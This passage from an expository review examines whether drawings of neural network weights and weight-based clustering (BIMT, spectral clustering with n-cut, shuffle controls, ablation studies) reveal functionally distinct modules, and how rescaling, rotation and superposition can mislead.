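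The penalty may also have changed what the network learned. Liu and colleagues conjecture that the BIMT embedding combines several representations because the combination has fewer large values than any single one. By contrast, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a simple two-layer network trained without such a penalty, each neuron almost always learns a single representation. If the conjecture is right, the BIMT network is easier to draw partly because it solves the problem differently, so its drawing would be a poor guide to ordinary networks trained on the same task.

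### A small transformer and handwritten digits

The drawings of the two remaining networks show which neurons are active more clearly than they show modules. One network is a two-layer transformer that receives one example of a multiplication, x1 and y1 = wx1, and must multiply a new number x by the same w. This w is an unknown slope that changes with each problem, not one of the network's weights. Even with BIMT, Q averaged only 0.16.

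The active neurons in the last block are easy to pick out in the drawing, but Liu and colleagues had to compare activations with the true slope, w, to find where the network represents it. Several neurons were correlated with the slope, but no single neuron determined it. Pairs of neurons predicted it better, and the slope depended nonlinearly on their two activations. In a second version of the task, x1 could be close to zero, which makes the slope y1/x1 very sensitive to small errors. The network's predictions were poor for such inputs, and a partly different set of neurons was correlated with the slope.

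The other network classifies handwritten digits. Its drawing shows that training removed connections to the pixels around the edge, which are always blank. Liu and colleagues also saw mostly negative weights in the middle layer and mostly positive ones in the last. They suggested that the network works by "pattern mismatching", treating the absence of certain patterns as evidence for a digit, but they did not test this claim about function by removing anything. The observation about signs is also uncertain, because in an appendix where they plotted the weights to check it, they describe the middle layer as mostly positive and the last as mostly negative.

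Networks like this one can also be used to test whether BIMT helps other methods. Nainani used activation patching to find neurons that matter for telling 8 from 3 and for telling 4 from 9. He took the first task to involve detecting circles and the second to involve straight lines. He kept the most important neurons as a circuit and measured how far its output scores were from the full network's.

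| Training | Difference in scores, 8 and 3 | Difference in scores, 4 and 9 |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 7.12 ± 1.59 |
| L1 | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 1.38 ± 0.27 |
| BIMT | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 1.33 ± 0.30 |

Circuits from BIMT networks were much more faithful than those from dense networks, but L1 alone accounts for most of that gain and did about as well as BIMT on the second task. The circuit search was less than 3% faster in a BIMT network than in a dense one. These results give some support to the idea that BIMT complements patching, but the support is much stronger for sparse weights than for visible modules. Nainani also had no independent evidence that the circuits detect circles or lines, since an 8 differs from a 3 in other ways too.

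### Sensitivity to the starting weights

A drawing shows one trained network, and another training run may produce a different network. Liu and colleagues tested this on modular addition by adding random noise to the starting weights. Noise with a standard deviation of only 0.000001 made the network quite different between the second layer and the output, although most modules stayed in the same positions. With entirely new starting weights, the patterns varied more, but the networks still tended to look like trees, with many copies of a small motif in which three neurons feed into one.

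Networks trained on this task therefore seem to form a tree with several branches fairly reliably, but the number of branches and their detailed wiring vary between networks. Liu and colleagues list this sensitivity as a limitation in the journal version and leave open whether the differences are superficial, with each network doing the same calculation in a different form, or fundamental.

Some of the variation between runs may well be superficial. In a study of modular addition, He et al. found that the frequencies in a neuron's starting weights compete during training, and that the frequency that prevails tends to be the one that starts out strongest and best aligned between the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. Two networks can therefore end up with different frequencies and still add numbers by the same method. This doesn't easily explain the effect of such tiny noise, though,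 because noise that small would rarely change which frequency starts ahead.

### Twenty tasks in one network

Most of these networks were trained on a single task, which leaves little room for parts to specialise. In *Growing Brains*, Liu and colleagues applied BIMT to a recurrent network trained on twenty tasks from Yang and colleagues' *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*. These tasks, such as remembering a stimulus and responding after a delay, imitate laboratory experiments on animals, and many share steps.

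The network had 400 hidden neurons on a 20 × 20 grid. After training, about 100 of them were important, and these sat mostly in the middle. Liu and colleagues grouped them into functional clusters by "task variance", which is roughly how much a neuron's activation varies during each task. Neurons that varied during the same tasks went into the same cluster. They then used two measures of whether the clusters were also compact in space:

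- the share of isolated neurons, meaning those with no member of their own cluster among their eight neighbours
- the average size of a cluster on the grid

For comparison, they randomly shuffled the positions of the important neurons 10,000 times and calculated both measures each time. The BIMT network scored well below the shuffled versions on both, so its clusters were much more compact than expected by chance. Clusters in networks trained ordinarily or with L1 alone were no more compact than chance. The result also held when the neurons were in a single row, and on a harder set of 84 tasks.

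The shuffles make this better evidence than a judgement by eye. They show that nearby neurons in BIMT networks tend to be active during the same tasks. This is not very surprising, because BIMT puts strongly connected neurons close together and connected neurons pass signals to each other. It also doesn't show that the clusters have separate functions, because task variance measures activity, not causal role.

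Task variance can miss specialisation that ablation reveals. In the absolute-value network, if reporting |x1| and reporting |x2| are treated as separate tasks and both inputs vary in the same way during both, all four hidden neurons vary equally in both tasks, yet ablation produces a perfect double dissociation. Task variance can also make an unused neuron look functional. A fifth neuron that copied a but had no outgoing connections would have the same task variance as a, but removing it would change nothing. Because task variance describes neurons one at a time, it could also miss a function spread across many of them.

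*Growing Brains* reports no test in which the researchers removed a cluster. Such tests on other multitask networks have had mixed results. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, removing some clusters harmed only tasks that shared a particular step, such as a delayed response, so task variance can be a useful guide to a cluster's function. *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* also reports tests with only one cluster active. A cluster's contribution to the same task could differ considerably depending on which type of input carried the information.

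Those experiments started from clusters of activity, whereas Zhang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks*, started from the connections. They trained recurrent networks to recognise human activities such as walking and lying down, with a penalty on long connections. In a representative network, a clustering algorithm found four distinct modules, which did not appear in a network trained without the penalty. Removing different modules had very different effects on different activities, so the modules specialised to some extent. But there was not one module per activity, since removing any one of three modules nearly destroyed the network's ability to recognise walking.

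## When does a picture of the weights mislead?

A connectivity graph shows the size and sign of every weight, but many different sets of weights can compute the same function. BIMT's swaps handle differences that come only from the order of the neurons. Rescaling and rotation change the weights themselves, so rearranging the neurons can't undo them.

### Rescaling a neuron

Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number:

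ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z), for α > 0.

A researcher can therefore multiply every weight into a hidden neuron (and its constant) by α and divide every weight out of it by α without changing the network's outputs. *Path-SGD* (2015) calls two such networks "rescaling equivalent", and *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) gives the rule for networks with any number of layers. Each hidden neuron has its own α, so infinitely many different pictures of the weights represent the same function.

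Suppose we multiply the weights into a and b in the absolute-value network by 100 and divide the weights out of them by 100. Line thickness is scaled to the largest weight in the layer, so half the lines in each layer become too thin to see.

| Connections | Original weights | New weights | New thickness |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 to a and b | 1, −1 | 100, −100 | full |
| x2 to c and d | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 1/100 |
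| a and b to y1 | 1, 1 | 0.01, 0.01 | 1/100 |
| c and d to y2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | full |

The network's outputs have not changed. For the inputs 3 and −2, neuron a has an activation of 300, and y1 is 300 × 0.01 = 3, as before. But the drawing now seems to show x1 feeding two neurons that lead nowhere, and two neurons with no inputs feeding y2. Someone who trusted it would conclude that the network ignores both of its inputs.

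Clustering works better, but not perfectly. If an algorithm uses the absolute weights as connection strengths, its best division is still the same two pieces, because no connection joins them. But Q falls from 0.50 to 0.04, because almost all of the connection strength is now in one piece and a random shuffle would put most of it there too. A researcher who looked only at Q would think the network had almost no modular structure.

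An L1 penalty removes this freedom. Suppose that the absolute values of a neuron's incoming weights and constant add up to p, and those of its outgoing weights add up to q. After rescaling by α, the neuron contributes

αp + q/α

to the penalty, which is smallest when the two terms are equal. Neuron a contributes 2 in the original network and 100.01 in the rescaled one, so training with the penalty would shrink the large weight and enlarge the small one until they matched. An L2 penalty has a similar effect. For a network trained without either, a researcher can do the balancing afterwards. *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (2026) shows that rescaling each neuron can always balance its incoming and outgoing weights, provided that it has some of both. Doing this before drawing the rescaled absolute-value network would bring back the original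 picture.

This answers only part of the objection for BIMT, which multiplies each weight by the length of its connection and so balances the length-weighted totals rather than the weights themselves. With the settings for the formula tasks, for example, a neuron could have one incoming connection of length 0.1, from directly below, and one outgoing connection of length 2.1, across the full width of the network. For a fixed product of the two weights, the penalty is lowest when the incoming weight is 21 times the outgoing one. If the product is 1, the weights are about 4.6 and 0.22. Long connections therefore tend to look thinner than their effect on the output warrants, and a person needs to see them to judge whether two modules are separate.

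Rescaling leaves a network's output exactly unchanged only for ReLU and similar functions. Liu and colleagues used the smooth function σ for their formula networks, and σ(2) is 1.76 while 2σ(1) is 1.46. Rescaling such a neuron changes the shape of its response, so the task helps determine the scale. The problem is worst in ReLU networks trained with no penalty on the weights.

### Rotating a layer

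Suppose that a network has to copy two inputs to two outputs through a hidden layer of two neurons that apply no fixed function. The obvious solution gives each input its own neuron, and its drawing has two separate chains. Another solution is

u = (x1 + x2)/√2, v = (x1 − x2)/√2,

y1 = (u + v)/√2 = x1, y2 = (u − v)/√2 = x2.

In this version every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, and all eight weights have the same size, about 0.71. Clustering can't recover the two chains, because no division of this graph has a Q above 0.

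The two copying jobs are still as separate as before. Changing x1 moves the pair (u, v) along the direction (1, 1)/√2, and changing x2 moves it along (1, −1)/√2, at right angles to the first. A researcher can remove a direction by subtracting the part of (u, v) that lies along it. The results for inputs 3 and −2 are as follows.

| Removed from the hidden layer | y1 (correct value 3) | y2 (correct value −2) |
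|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3 | −2 |
| neuron u | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| neuron v | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| direction (1, 1)/√2 | 0 | −2 |
| direction (1, −1)/√2 | 3 | 0 |

Removing either direction deletes one output and leaves the other unchanged, but removing either neuron damages both outputs. Ablating single neurons would therefore be as misleading here as looking at the drawing.

An L1 penalty also helps with rotation. The absolute weights sum to 4 in the version with two chains and to about 5.66 in the rotated version, so the penalty favours the two-chain version, which is easy to read. An L2 penalty favours neither version, because the squared weights sum to 4 in both.

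ReLU also limits how neurons can be rotated without changing the network's output. It acts on each neuron separately, so mixing neurons beforehand generally changes the result in a way that later weights can't reverse. Values can be rotated exactly mainly where they pass between layers without a fixed function like ReLU, as in the shared set of values that a transformer's layers read from and add to. But even with ReLU, a network can still compute along directions that mix several neurons, and a researcher then has to search for those directions.

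### Searching for the right directions

Saha and colleagues developed a search of this kind. They take the activations h of a layer, transform them into z = Qh, and divide z into three blocks, one for function A, one for function B and one for everything else. They allow three kinds of transformation:

- Unit: Q reorders the neurons without mixing them.
- Orthogonal: Q rotates the activations and preserves all lengths and angles.
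- Linear: Q can be any invertible linear map, with a limit on how unevenly it stretches different directions.

Every reordering is an orthogonal map, and every orthogonal map is linear, so the strictest of these three kinds of map that separates two functions indicates how the network arranges them.

For recurrent networks, the researchers train Q by gradient descent together with two linear readouts. One readout must produce the answers to task A from the first block alone, and the other the answers to task B from the second block alone. The researchers then test the result by ablation. At every time step, they apply Q, set one block to zero, apply the inverse of Q, and let the network continue.

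Their double-dissociation score is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops, with negative results counted as zero. The table gives all the scores for the two unrelated cognitive tasks in the tanh and softplus networks. Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU.

| How the researchers chose what to ablate | tanh | softplus |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, ranked by task variance | 0.00 | 0.59 |
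| Neurons, best reassignment found | 0.08 | 0.59 to 0.73 |
| Directions, by rotation | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Directions, by linear map | 0.47 | 0.70 |

One possible reason single neurons do so much worse in the tanh networks is that tanh is almost a straight line near zero, so rotating small activations changes little. Softplus, by contrast, treats positive and negative values very differently.

The search procedure tends to favour the more flexible maps. The linear search starts from the best rotation, and the researchers keep whichever version gives the largest selective drops in a preliminary test, so the values should increase somewhat down the table. This bias probably doesn't explain a jump from 0.08 to 0.37.

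A more serious worry is that a flexible enough map could make two tasks appear dissociated in any network. Several controls are evidence against this. When one task extended the other, or the two shared their main computation, no linear map scored above about 0.05 in either type of network.

Saha and colleagues ran further controls on ten tanh networks trained to report the motion or colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue. Linear maps trained on the correct answers scored 0.26 on average. Random maps that stretched the activations to the same degree scored 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01.

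In those ten networks, only a linear map separated the two functions; reordering and rotation did not. Removing the motion block lowered accuracy on motion from 87% to 51%, but accuracy on colour only to 84%. Removing the colour block lowered accuracy on colour to 56%, but accuracy on motion only to 85%. Because random guessing would give 50%, the maximum possible score is about 0.37, and a score of 0.26 is quite close to that. The separation was incomplete, though. Removing the third block, which belonged to neither function, lowered both accuracies to about 72%, so the two functions also shared something.

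In the same networks, a direction can carry information even though the network doesn't depend on that direction. The researchers found single directions that accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the strength of the motion signal, and others that did the same for the colour signal. Removing any one of them changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

Saha and colleagues also applied the search to image and language models, but tested it there by retrieval instead of ablation. For images, they trained Q on pairs that shared either content or artistic style, then looked up each test image's nearest neighbours using one block at a time. In Swin-Base, an image classifier, after a linear map the style block found 16 times as many same-style neighbours as the content block. The ratio was 7 after a rotation and 1.1 after reordering. The content block's advantage in finding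 matching content was smaller, at 5.3, 2.6 and 1.02 times, respectively. Style separated only weakly in ResNet image classifiers.

For language, the researchers compared sentence structure with meaning in Pythia 410M, a small language model. They took each block's lead over the other on its own task and divided it by that block's own accuracy on the single nearest neighbour.

| Transformation | Sentence structure | Meaning |
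|---|---|---|
| Reordering | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Rotation | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Linear map | 0.94 | 0.66 |

Retrieval shows that the two kinds of information occupy different directions. It doesn't show that the model uses them separately, or that removing one would leave the other working. These results are therefore weaker evidence of functional modules than those from recurrent networks. Saha and colleagues suggest behavioural tests as a next step.

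Their method also requires a researcher to name the two functions in advance and supply answers or paired examples for each, so it can confirm a suspected division but can't list the modules of an unfamiliar network. It works from activations, not weights. In the copying example, someone who had found the right Q could use it to redraw the weights as two separate chains. This wouldn't be enough in a tanh network, because tanh acts on the original neurons and can mix the new coordinates again at every step.

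### What passes along the lines

A connection contributes its weight multiplied by the earlier neuron's activation, but a drawing shows only the weight. In the rescaled absolute-value network, a weight of 0.01 on an activation of 300 contributes more than a weight of 1 on an activation of 2. Penalties can't remove this problem at the input layer, because the data fix the scale there. If x1 were a length in millimetres instead of metres, its weights would have to be a thousand times smaller for the network to compute the same function.

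Many thin lines can also add up to more than one thick line. Suppose a neuron has one incoming weight of 1 and 400 incoming weights of 0.01, and every earlier neuron has an activation of 1. The thick line contributes 1 and the thin lines together contribute 4. If the 400 activations were instead independent, each 1 or -1 with equal probability, their contributions would mostly cancel, and their total would typically be about 0.2 in size. The weights are the same in both cases, so whether the thin lines matter depends on the activations, which a picture of the weights doesn't show.

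In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem with InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They generally looked at the largest weights because there were too many small ones to inspect, and they said they didn't know how much the small ones mattered.

They compared weights to the instructions of a compiled program, which are hard to follow until someone names the variables. To name a neuron, they generated an image that activates it strongly. Using these images as labels, they could see that one neuron detects cars by combining windows above with wheels below. The weights alone would have shown only that certain numbered neurons excite another in certain positions. Generating the images requires running the network, so this reading of the weights also depended on activations.

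Voss and colleagues also multiplied the weights of neighbouring layers together, ignoring the fixed functions between them, to see how neurons affect each other across several layers. This sometimes reveals a simpler pattern. For instance, one neuron combines several detectors that distinguish black and white from colour, and the multiplied weights show that together they detect an absence of colour in the centre of the image.

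But the multiplied weights can be badly wrong when the fixed function matters. Some neurons in InceptionV1 detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. Fine texture on a given side excites the neuron through one route and inhibits it through another, so the multiplied weights cancel and seem to show no influence.

The absolute-value network is an extreme case. The route from x1 to y1 through a contributes 1 × 1 and the route through b contributes −1 × 1, for a total of 0. The routes from x2 to y2 also sum to 0, so a drawing of the multiplied weights would be blank, even though each output depends entirely on its input.

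### More features than neurons

A network can represent more properties of the input, called features, than it has neurons. This is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated in small trained networks. It works best when few features occur at the same time.

For example, two neurons can store three features if each feature has its own direction, 120 degrees from the others:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87), (−0.5, −0.87).

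To read a feature back, the network multiplies the two activations by the coordinates of that feature's direction, adds the products, and applies ReLU. If only the first feature is present, with value 1, the three sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns them into the correct values, 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are both present, each comes out as 0.5 instead of 1.

In a drawing of this network, the first neuron connects to all three features and the second to two of them, so the features don't form separate groups. Multiplying the weights out gives a picture that is no more accurate, in which each feature has a weight of −0.5 to each of the others. These weights exist only because the network has more features than neurons, but they make it look as if the features are meant to suppress one another.

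Rotation doesn't solve the problem either. Removing the first feature's direction reduces the other two from 1 to 0.75, and no linear map can delete the first and preserve the others exactly, because three directions in two dimensions can't be independent. However, superposition doesn't rule out functional modules. Features that share neurons may all serve the same function, and Saha and colleagues treat whether two functions can be separated as a different question.

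*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies the unwanted connections that superposition creates between features, called interference weights. When the researchers put 128 features into 16 dimensions, the interference weights overlapped in size with the useful ones, so ignoring small weights couldn't separate the two. Comparing networks may help, because in a simpler version, the useful weights were consistently positive in two networks trained from different random starts, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. The researchers describe these findings as preliminary.

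In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found the same problem in a transformer with one layer and 2.9 million parameters, trained on real text. They multiplied out its weight matrices to get about 331 million direct connections between tokens (pieces of words), their positions, the model's internal features and its predictions. They then measured how much the model's loss changed when they removed each connection in samples of these.

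The largest weight from the token "IN" to a prediction favours "utions" as the next token, which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. In other cases the largest weights are sensible. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, they point to the beginnings of Chinese characters. Across the whole model, both helpful and harmful connections occurred throughout the full range of weight sizes.

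Large weights can also cancel out. A feature that responds to line breaks gets its strongest positive inputs from the token's position in the text. Position also reaches that feature through the model's attention heads, with almost exactly the opposite effect, so the two add up to nearly a constant.

Turner and colleagues had more success when they ranked connections by their effect on the model's predictions, which they estimated from about 537 million tokens of text. Removing the lowest-ranked 70% raised the loss by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. For comparison, the model's training loss ended at about 3.3. Ranking by size did far worse at every level of removal. Even so, a drawing of the remaining 15% would have around 50 million lines.

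Superposition was probably a smaller problem in the BIMT networks because most of them had more neurons than their tasks needed. A network that has to represent thousands of features can't give each one its own neuron, however strong the penalty.

### How well do people judge such drawings?

Even when the drawing is faithful, a person has to see the modules in it. No study appears to have tested how reliably people find modules in drawings of neural networks, but there are experiments on drawings of other networks.

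Abdelaal, Schiele and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative Evaluation of Bipartite, Node-Link, and Matrix-Based Network Representations*, asked 150 people recruited online to count the clusters in networks of about 500 points. Average accuracy was 0.81 for a layout in which an algorithm could move connected points close together, 0.77 for a grid with a mark for each connection, and 0.66 for two parallel columns of points with lines between them. The two-column layout most resembles a layer of a connectivity graph. People were more likely to count too few clusters than too many.

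Al-Naami, Médoc and colleagues (2024) report in *Improved Visual Saliency of Graph Clusters with Orderable Node-Link Layouts* that the order of the points makes a large difference. They asked 139 people to count clusters in drawings that contained three to seven, and scored each answer by how close it was to the true number, so answering four when there were five earned 80%. In the best layout that let an algorithm place the points freely, the median score was 100% for dense, well-separated clusters and between 67% and 80% for looser or less separated ones.

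When the points instead stood along a line or a circle, with each cluster's members side by side, the median was 100% for every type of network, but that order required knowing the true clusters. When an algorithm worked out the order from the connections, the median for the harder networks fell to roughly 75% to 85%. BIMT also uses its swaps to look for a good order based on the connections, so the lower figures are probably the better guide to what the swaps could achieve.

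The layout can also change how many clusters people see. In one task, Al-Naami and colleagues asked people to outline the clusters in an easy network of 100 points, which had four clusters. The outlines marked four clusters when the points were in a line, five when an algorithm had placed them freely, and six when they were in a circle.

People's expectations also affect what they see in a picture of the weights. *Evaluating Effects of Background Stories on Graph Perception* (2021) found that background stories affected how accurately people identified communities in a network, partly because some stories implied how many to expect. Liu and colleagues also had an idea of what to expect, because they looked at networks trained on formulas with known parts. Knowing the formula probably made real modules easier to find, but an expectation can also lead people to mistake a coincidence for confirmation,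 as happened with the nine neurons in the permutation network.

These experiments are only a rough guide, because lines in a connectivity graph also vary in thickness and colour, and the people who read such graphs usually have more training. A direct test would be fairly easy. Researchers could ask people who don't know the task to circle the modules in drawings of trained networks, then ablate each circled group to see whether it has a function of its own.

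## Do groups found in ordinary networks' weights have distinct functions?

Most networks aren't trained with a method like BIMT, and many are far too large to draw. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) looked for modules in more ordinary networks using spectral clustering, an algorithm that needs only the weights.

### Scoring a division of the network

Filan and colleagues represent a network as a graph in which neurons are nodes, connections are edges, and the strength of an edge is the absolute value of its weight. The graph leaves out constant (bias) terms and activations. Image classifiers are often convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image. For these, each node is a channel (all the neurons that share a filter), and the strength of an edge is the sum of the absolute weights between two channels.

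The normalised cut, or n-cut, scores a division of this graph into k groups:

n-cut = W₁/vol₁ + W₂/vol₂ + … + W_k/vol_k

Here W₁ is the total strength of the edges that leave group 1. To get vol₁, we add up the strengths of all the edges at each neuron in the group, so an edge inside the group counts twice, once at each end. A lower n-cut means a cleaner division.

For example, take four nodes p, q, r and s. An edge of strength 1 joins p to q, another joins r to s, and a weak edge of strength 0.1 joins q to r. In the group {p, q}, the edges at p add up to 1 and those at q to 1.1, so the volume is 2.1, and edges with a total strength of 0.1 leave the group. The numbers for {r, s} are the same, so

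n-cut = 0.1/2.1 + 0.1/2.1 ≈ 0.095.

If we instead divide the nodes into {p, r} and {q, s}, every edge crosses between the groups, so the n-cut is 2, the maximum for two groups.

Dividing by the volume makes the algorithm less likely to put a single weakly connected neuron in a group of its own. All of that neuron's edges would leave the group, so the group would add 1 to the n-cut however weak the edges were.

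Finding the best division exactly would take too long in a large network, so spectral clustering approximates it. The algorithm gives each neuron k coordinates, chosen so that strongly connected neurons tend to get similar ones, and groups neurons whose coordinates are close together. The coordinates come from eigenvectors of the matrix D⁻¹(D − A), where A holds the edge strengths and D holds each neuron's total edge strength. In the example, the first eigenvector has the same value at every node, so it doesn't distinguish them. The second has the values 1, 0.91, −0.91 and −1 at p, q, r and s, which separates p and q from r and s.

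The researcher still has to choose k, the number of groups. Filan and colleagues used 12 and got similar results with 4, 7 and 10, but not with 2.

### Why compare with shuffled weights?

A network can have a low n-cut even if training didn't organise its neurons into groups. If most of its weights are zero, even a random arrangement of the rest will have places where a cut removes little weight. In the extreme case, where every neuron has only one connection, the network consists of separate pairs, and the n-cut can be zero whatever the network learned.

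Filan and colleagues therefore randomly shuffle the weights within each layer, cluster the shuffled network in the same way, and repeat this many times. The shuffled networks have the same weights as the original in different places, so if the original has a lower n-cut than nearly all of them, the arrangement of its weights must be responsible. Filan and colleagues call this comparison relative clusterability and the n-cut on its own absolute clusterability.

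The same caution applies to the Q scores of the BIMT networks. Q subtracts the score that one division would get by chance, but an algorithm that searches many divisions will find some that score well even in a random sparse network. Sparsity alone may therefore explain part of the large rise in Q from L1 training.

### How clusterable are trained networks?

The first version of this work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), used networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. After ordinary training, the researchers pruned each network by gradually setting its smallest weights to zero as training continued, until 90% of all weights were zero. They then divided the network's neurons into four groups and compared the network with 320 shuffled versions of itself. Some networks were also trained with dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training.

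| Images | Dropout | Networks that beat all 320 shuffles | Average n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | no | 7 of 10 | 2.00 | 2.04 |
| MNIST (digits) | yes | 10 of 10 | 1.84 | 2.04 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | no | 10 of 10 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | yes | 10 of 10 | 1.73 | 2.01 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | no | 1 of 10 | 2.06 | 2.00 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | yes | 9 of 10 | 1.84 | 2.00 |

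Most of these networks were only slightly more clusterable than chance. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's connection strength that leaves the group. For the digit networks without dropout, this share was 50%, compared with 51% after shuffling. Even in the most clusterable set, the clothing networks with dropout, it was 43%. The paper describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks without dropout were less clusterable than all of their shuffled versions.

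Experiments on random images with random labels help explain where the clusters come from. When there were too many images for the networks to learn, pruned networks were no more clusterable than their shuffles. When there were only 3,000 images, networks without dropout memorised the labels, and all ten were more clusterable than every one of their shuffles, with an average n-cut of 1.88 against 2.01 for the shuffles. So clusters seem to come from learning something, not just from running the training algorithm. But random labels have no meaningful sub-tasks, and the networks that memorised them were about as clusterable as the ones that learned to recognise clothing, which is a good reason not to assume that a cluster has a function a person could name.

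The 2021 paper tested more kinds of network, dividing each into 12 groups and comparing it with 50 shuffles. In fully connected networks, pruning lowered the n-cut, and dropout lowered it both in absolute terms and relative to the shuffles. Results for convolutional networks were less consistent. In small ones, pruning didn't improve the comparison with shuffles. Medium-sized ones trained on CIFAR-10 usually did no better than their shuffles unless the researchers used both dropout and pruning.

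Filan and colleagues also tested six large networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The networks were reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffles. This is probably their most important result, because these were standard networks that they had not trained or pruned themselves.

They also tried tasks that might encourage a division of labour. In one, each image held two digits side by side, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. They expected these networks to be more clusterable than networks trained on images where both digits were the same and the task was only to name that digit, because adding allows the two digits to be processed separately at first. The networks that added were more clusterable relative to their shuffles, but their n-cuts were no lower.

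### Does removing a group do unusual damage?

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) directly tested what the groups do, which the earlier comparisons did not. They divided smaller networks into 16 groups and ImageNet networks into 32, then split each group by layer because neurons at different depths tend to do different things. They compared each resulting group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

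The first test measured how far the network's accuracy fell when the group was removed. The second used feature visualisation to generate an image meant to activate the whole group strongly, as Voss and colleagues did for single neurons. If one image can do this, the group's neurons probably respond to related features.

Hod and colleagues summarised each test in two ways. The Fisher statistic depends on how each group ranks against its 19 random counterparts:

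Fisher statistic = −(1/n) Σ log p

Here n is the number of groups and p is a group's rank as a fraction, from 0.025 for first place among the 20 to 0.975 for last. If the groups were no different from random ones, the statistic would average 0.98. A group in first place contributes 3.69, one in the middle about 0.7 and one in last place 0.03, so a few top-ranked groups can raise the statistic a lot.

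The effect measure describes the typical group instead. It is the average of

2x/(x + μ),

where x is the result for the real group and μ is the average for its random counterparts. A value of 1 means no difference. The table gives the results of removing groups that the researchers found by clustering the weights of the whole network.

| Network and images | Fisher statistic (0.98 by chance) | Effect measure (1 if no different) |
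|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.123 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.837 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.682 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.205 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.926 |

The two measures agree for VGG-16. Many of its groups were unusually important, and so was the typical group. Its effect measure of 1.205 is what we would get if removing each group did about 1.5 times as much damage as removing a random group.

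The two measures disagree for the VGG network trained on CIFAR-10. The Fisher statistic is well above chance, but an effect measure of 0.682 corresponds to about half the damage of a random group. This can happen when a few groups matter a great deal and most matter very little. For example, if four groups in ten ranked first and the other six ranked last, the Fisher statistic would be about 1.49. One possible explanation is that clustering puts the less useful neurons in groups of their own, whereas a random group usually includes a few neurons that matter.

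Hod and colleagues count this as a positive result because the clustering did find some special groups. I think that's fair if the method is used as they suggest, to choose which groups to study first. But a researcher who picked a group at random from that network and assumed it was important would usually be wrong.

An important group also need not have a distinct function. Hod and colleagues looked for distinct functions by checking whether removing a group harmed some classes of image much more than others, such as dogs more than vehicles. It generally didn't. In VGG-16, the damage varied less between classes than it did for random groups, with a Fisher statistic of 0.49 and an effect measure of 0.790.

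This doesn't rule out other kinds of specialisation, since a group might detect a texture or shape that many classes share. The visualisation test gives some support for that idea, with a Fisher statistic of 1.72 for VGG-16, although the typical group scored only about 9% higher than a random group. Neither test showed a double dissociation, in which different groups perform two tasks separately.

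They also repeated everything with groups of neurons whose activations rose and fell together. Overall, these groups did no better than the ones based on weights. In VGG-16, removing the activation-based groups gave Fisher statistics of 1.89 when the whole network was clustered at once and 1.66 when each layer was clustered separately, compared with 2.54 and 2.15 for the weight-based groups. The activation-based groups did clearly better in the visualisation test on the CIFAR-10 network, where they scored 2.34 and 2.67, compared with 1.46 and 1.00 for the weight-based groups. They may have an advantage in that test because neurons that are active together should be easier to activate with a single image.

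So clustering weights loses surprisingly little compared with clustering activations. But neither kind of group is a very good guide to function, so doing as well as activations is a fairly modest result.

### Same inputs or same effects?

Two neurons might have the same function because they respond to the same inputs, or because they affect the same outputs. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, tested whether these definitions lead to the same groups. They trained 249 usable networks on MNIST and measured how similar each pair of neurons was in eight ways. Four "upstream" measures were based on how inputs affect the neurons, and four "downstream" measures were based on how the neurons affect the output or the loss. Measures of the same kind mostly produced similar groups, but the upstream groups had little in common with the downstream ones.

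A small change to the absolute-value network shows how this can happen. Suppose we reconnect its hidden neurons so that the outputs are

y1 = a + c = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2),

y2 = b + d = ReLU(−x1) + ReLU(−x2).

Neuron a belongs with b if we group neurons by their inputs, because both depend on x1, but with c if we group them by their effects, because both feed y1. The graph is now a ring of eight nodes with equal edges, and the best division into two groups cuts the ring into equal halves, with an n-cut of 0.5. Two of the four ways to do that put a with b, and the other two put a with c, so we can't choose between the groupings from the weights alone.

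Lange and colleagues also found that dropout raised the modularity of the similarities between neurons more than the L1 or L2 penalty did, although they had expected it to lower modularity by spreading each function over many neurons. The number of groups hardly changed, but the neurons within each group became near-copies of each other, perhaps so that one could replace another that training had switched off. They suggest that this may be why dropout made the weights more clusterable in the study by Filan and colleagues. If they are right, some of the clearest clusters in that study are sets of redundant copies, which is not what most people mean by a module. Hod's first test would not necessarily distinguish these sets from modules, because removing all the copies at once could still do unusual damage.

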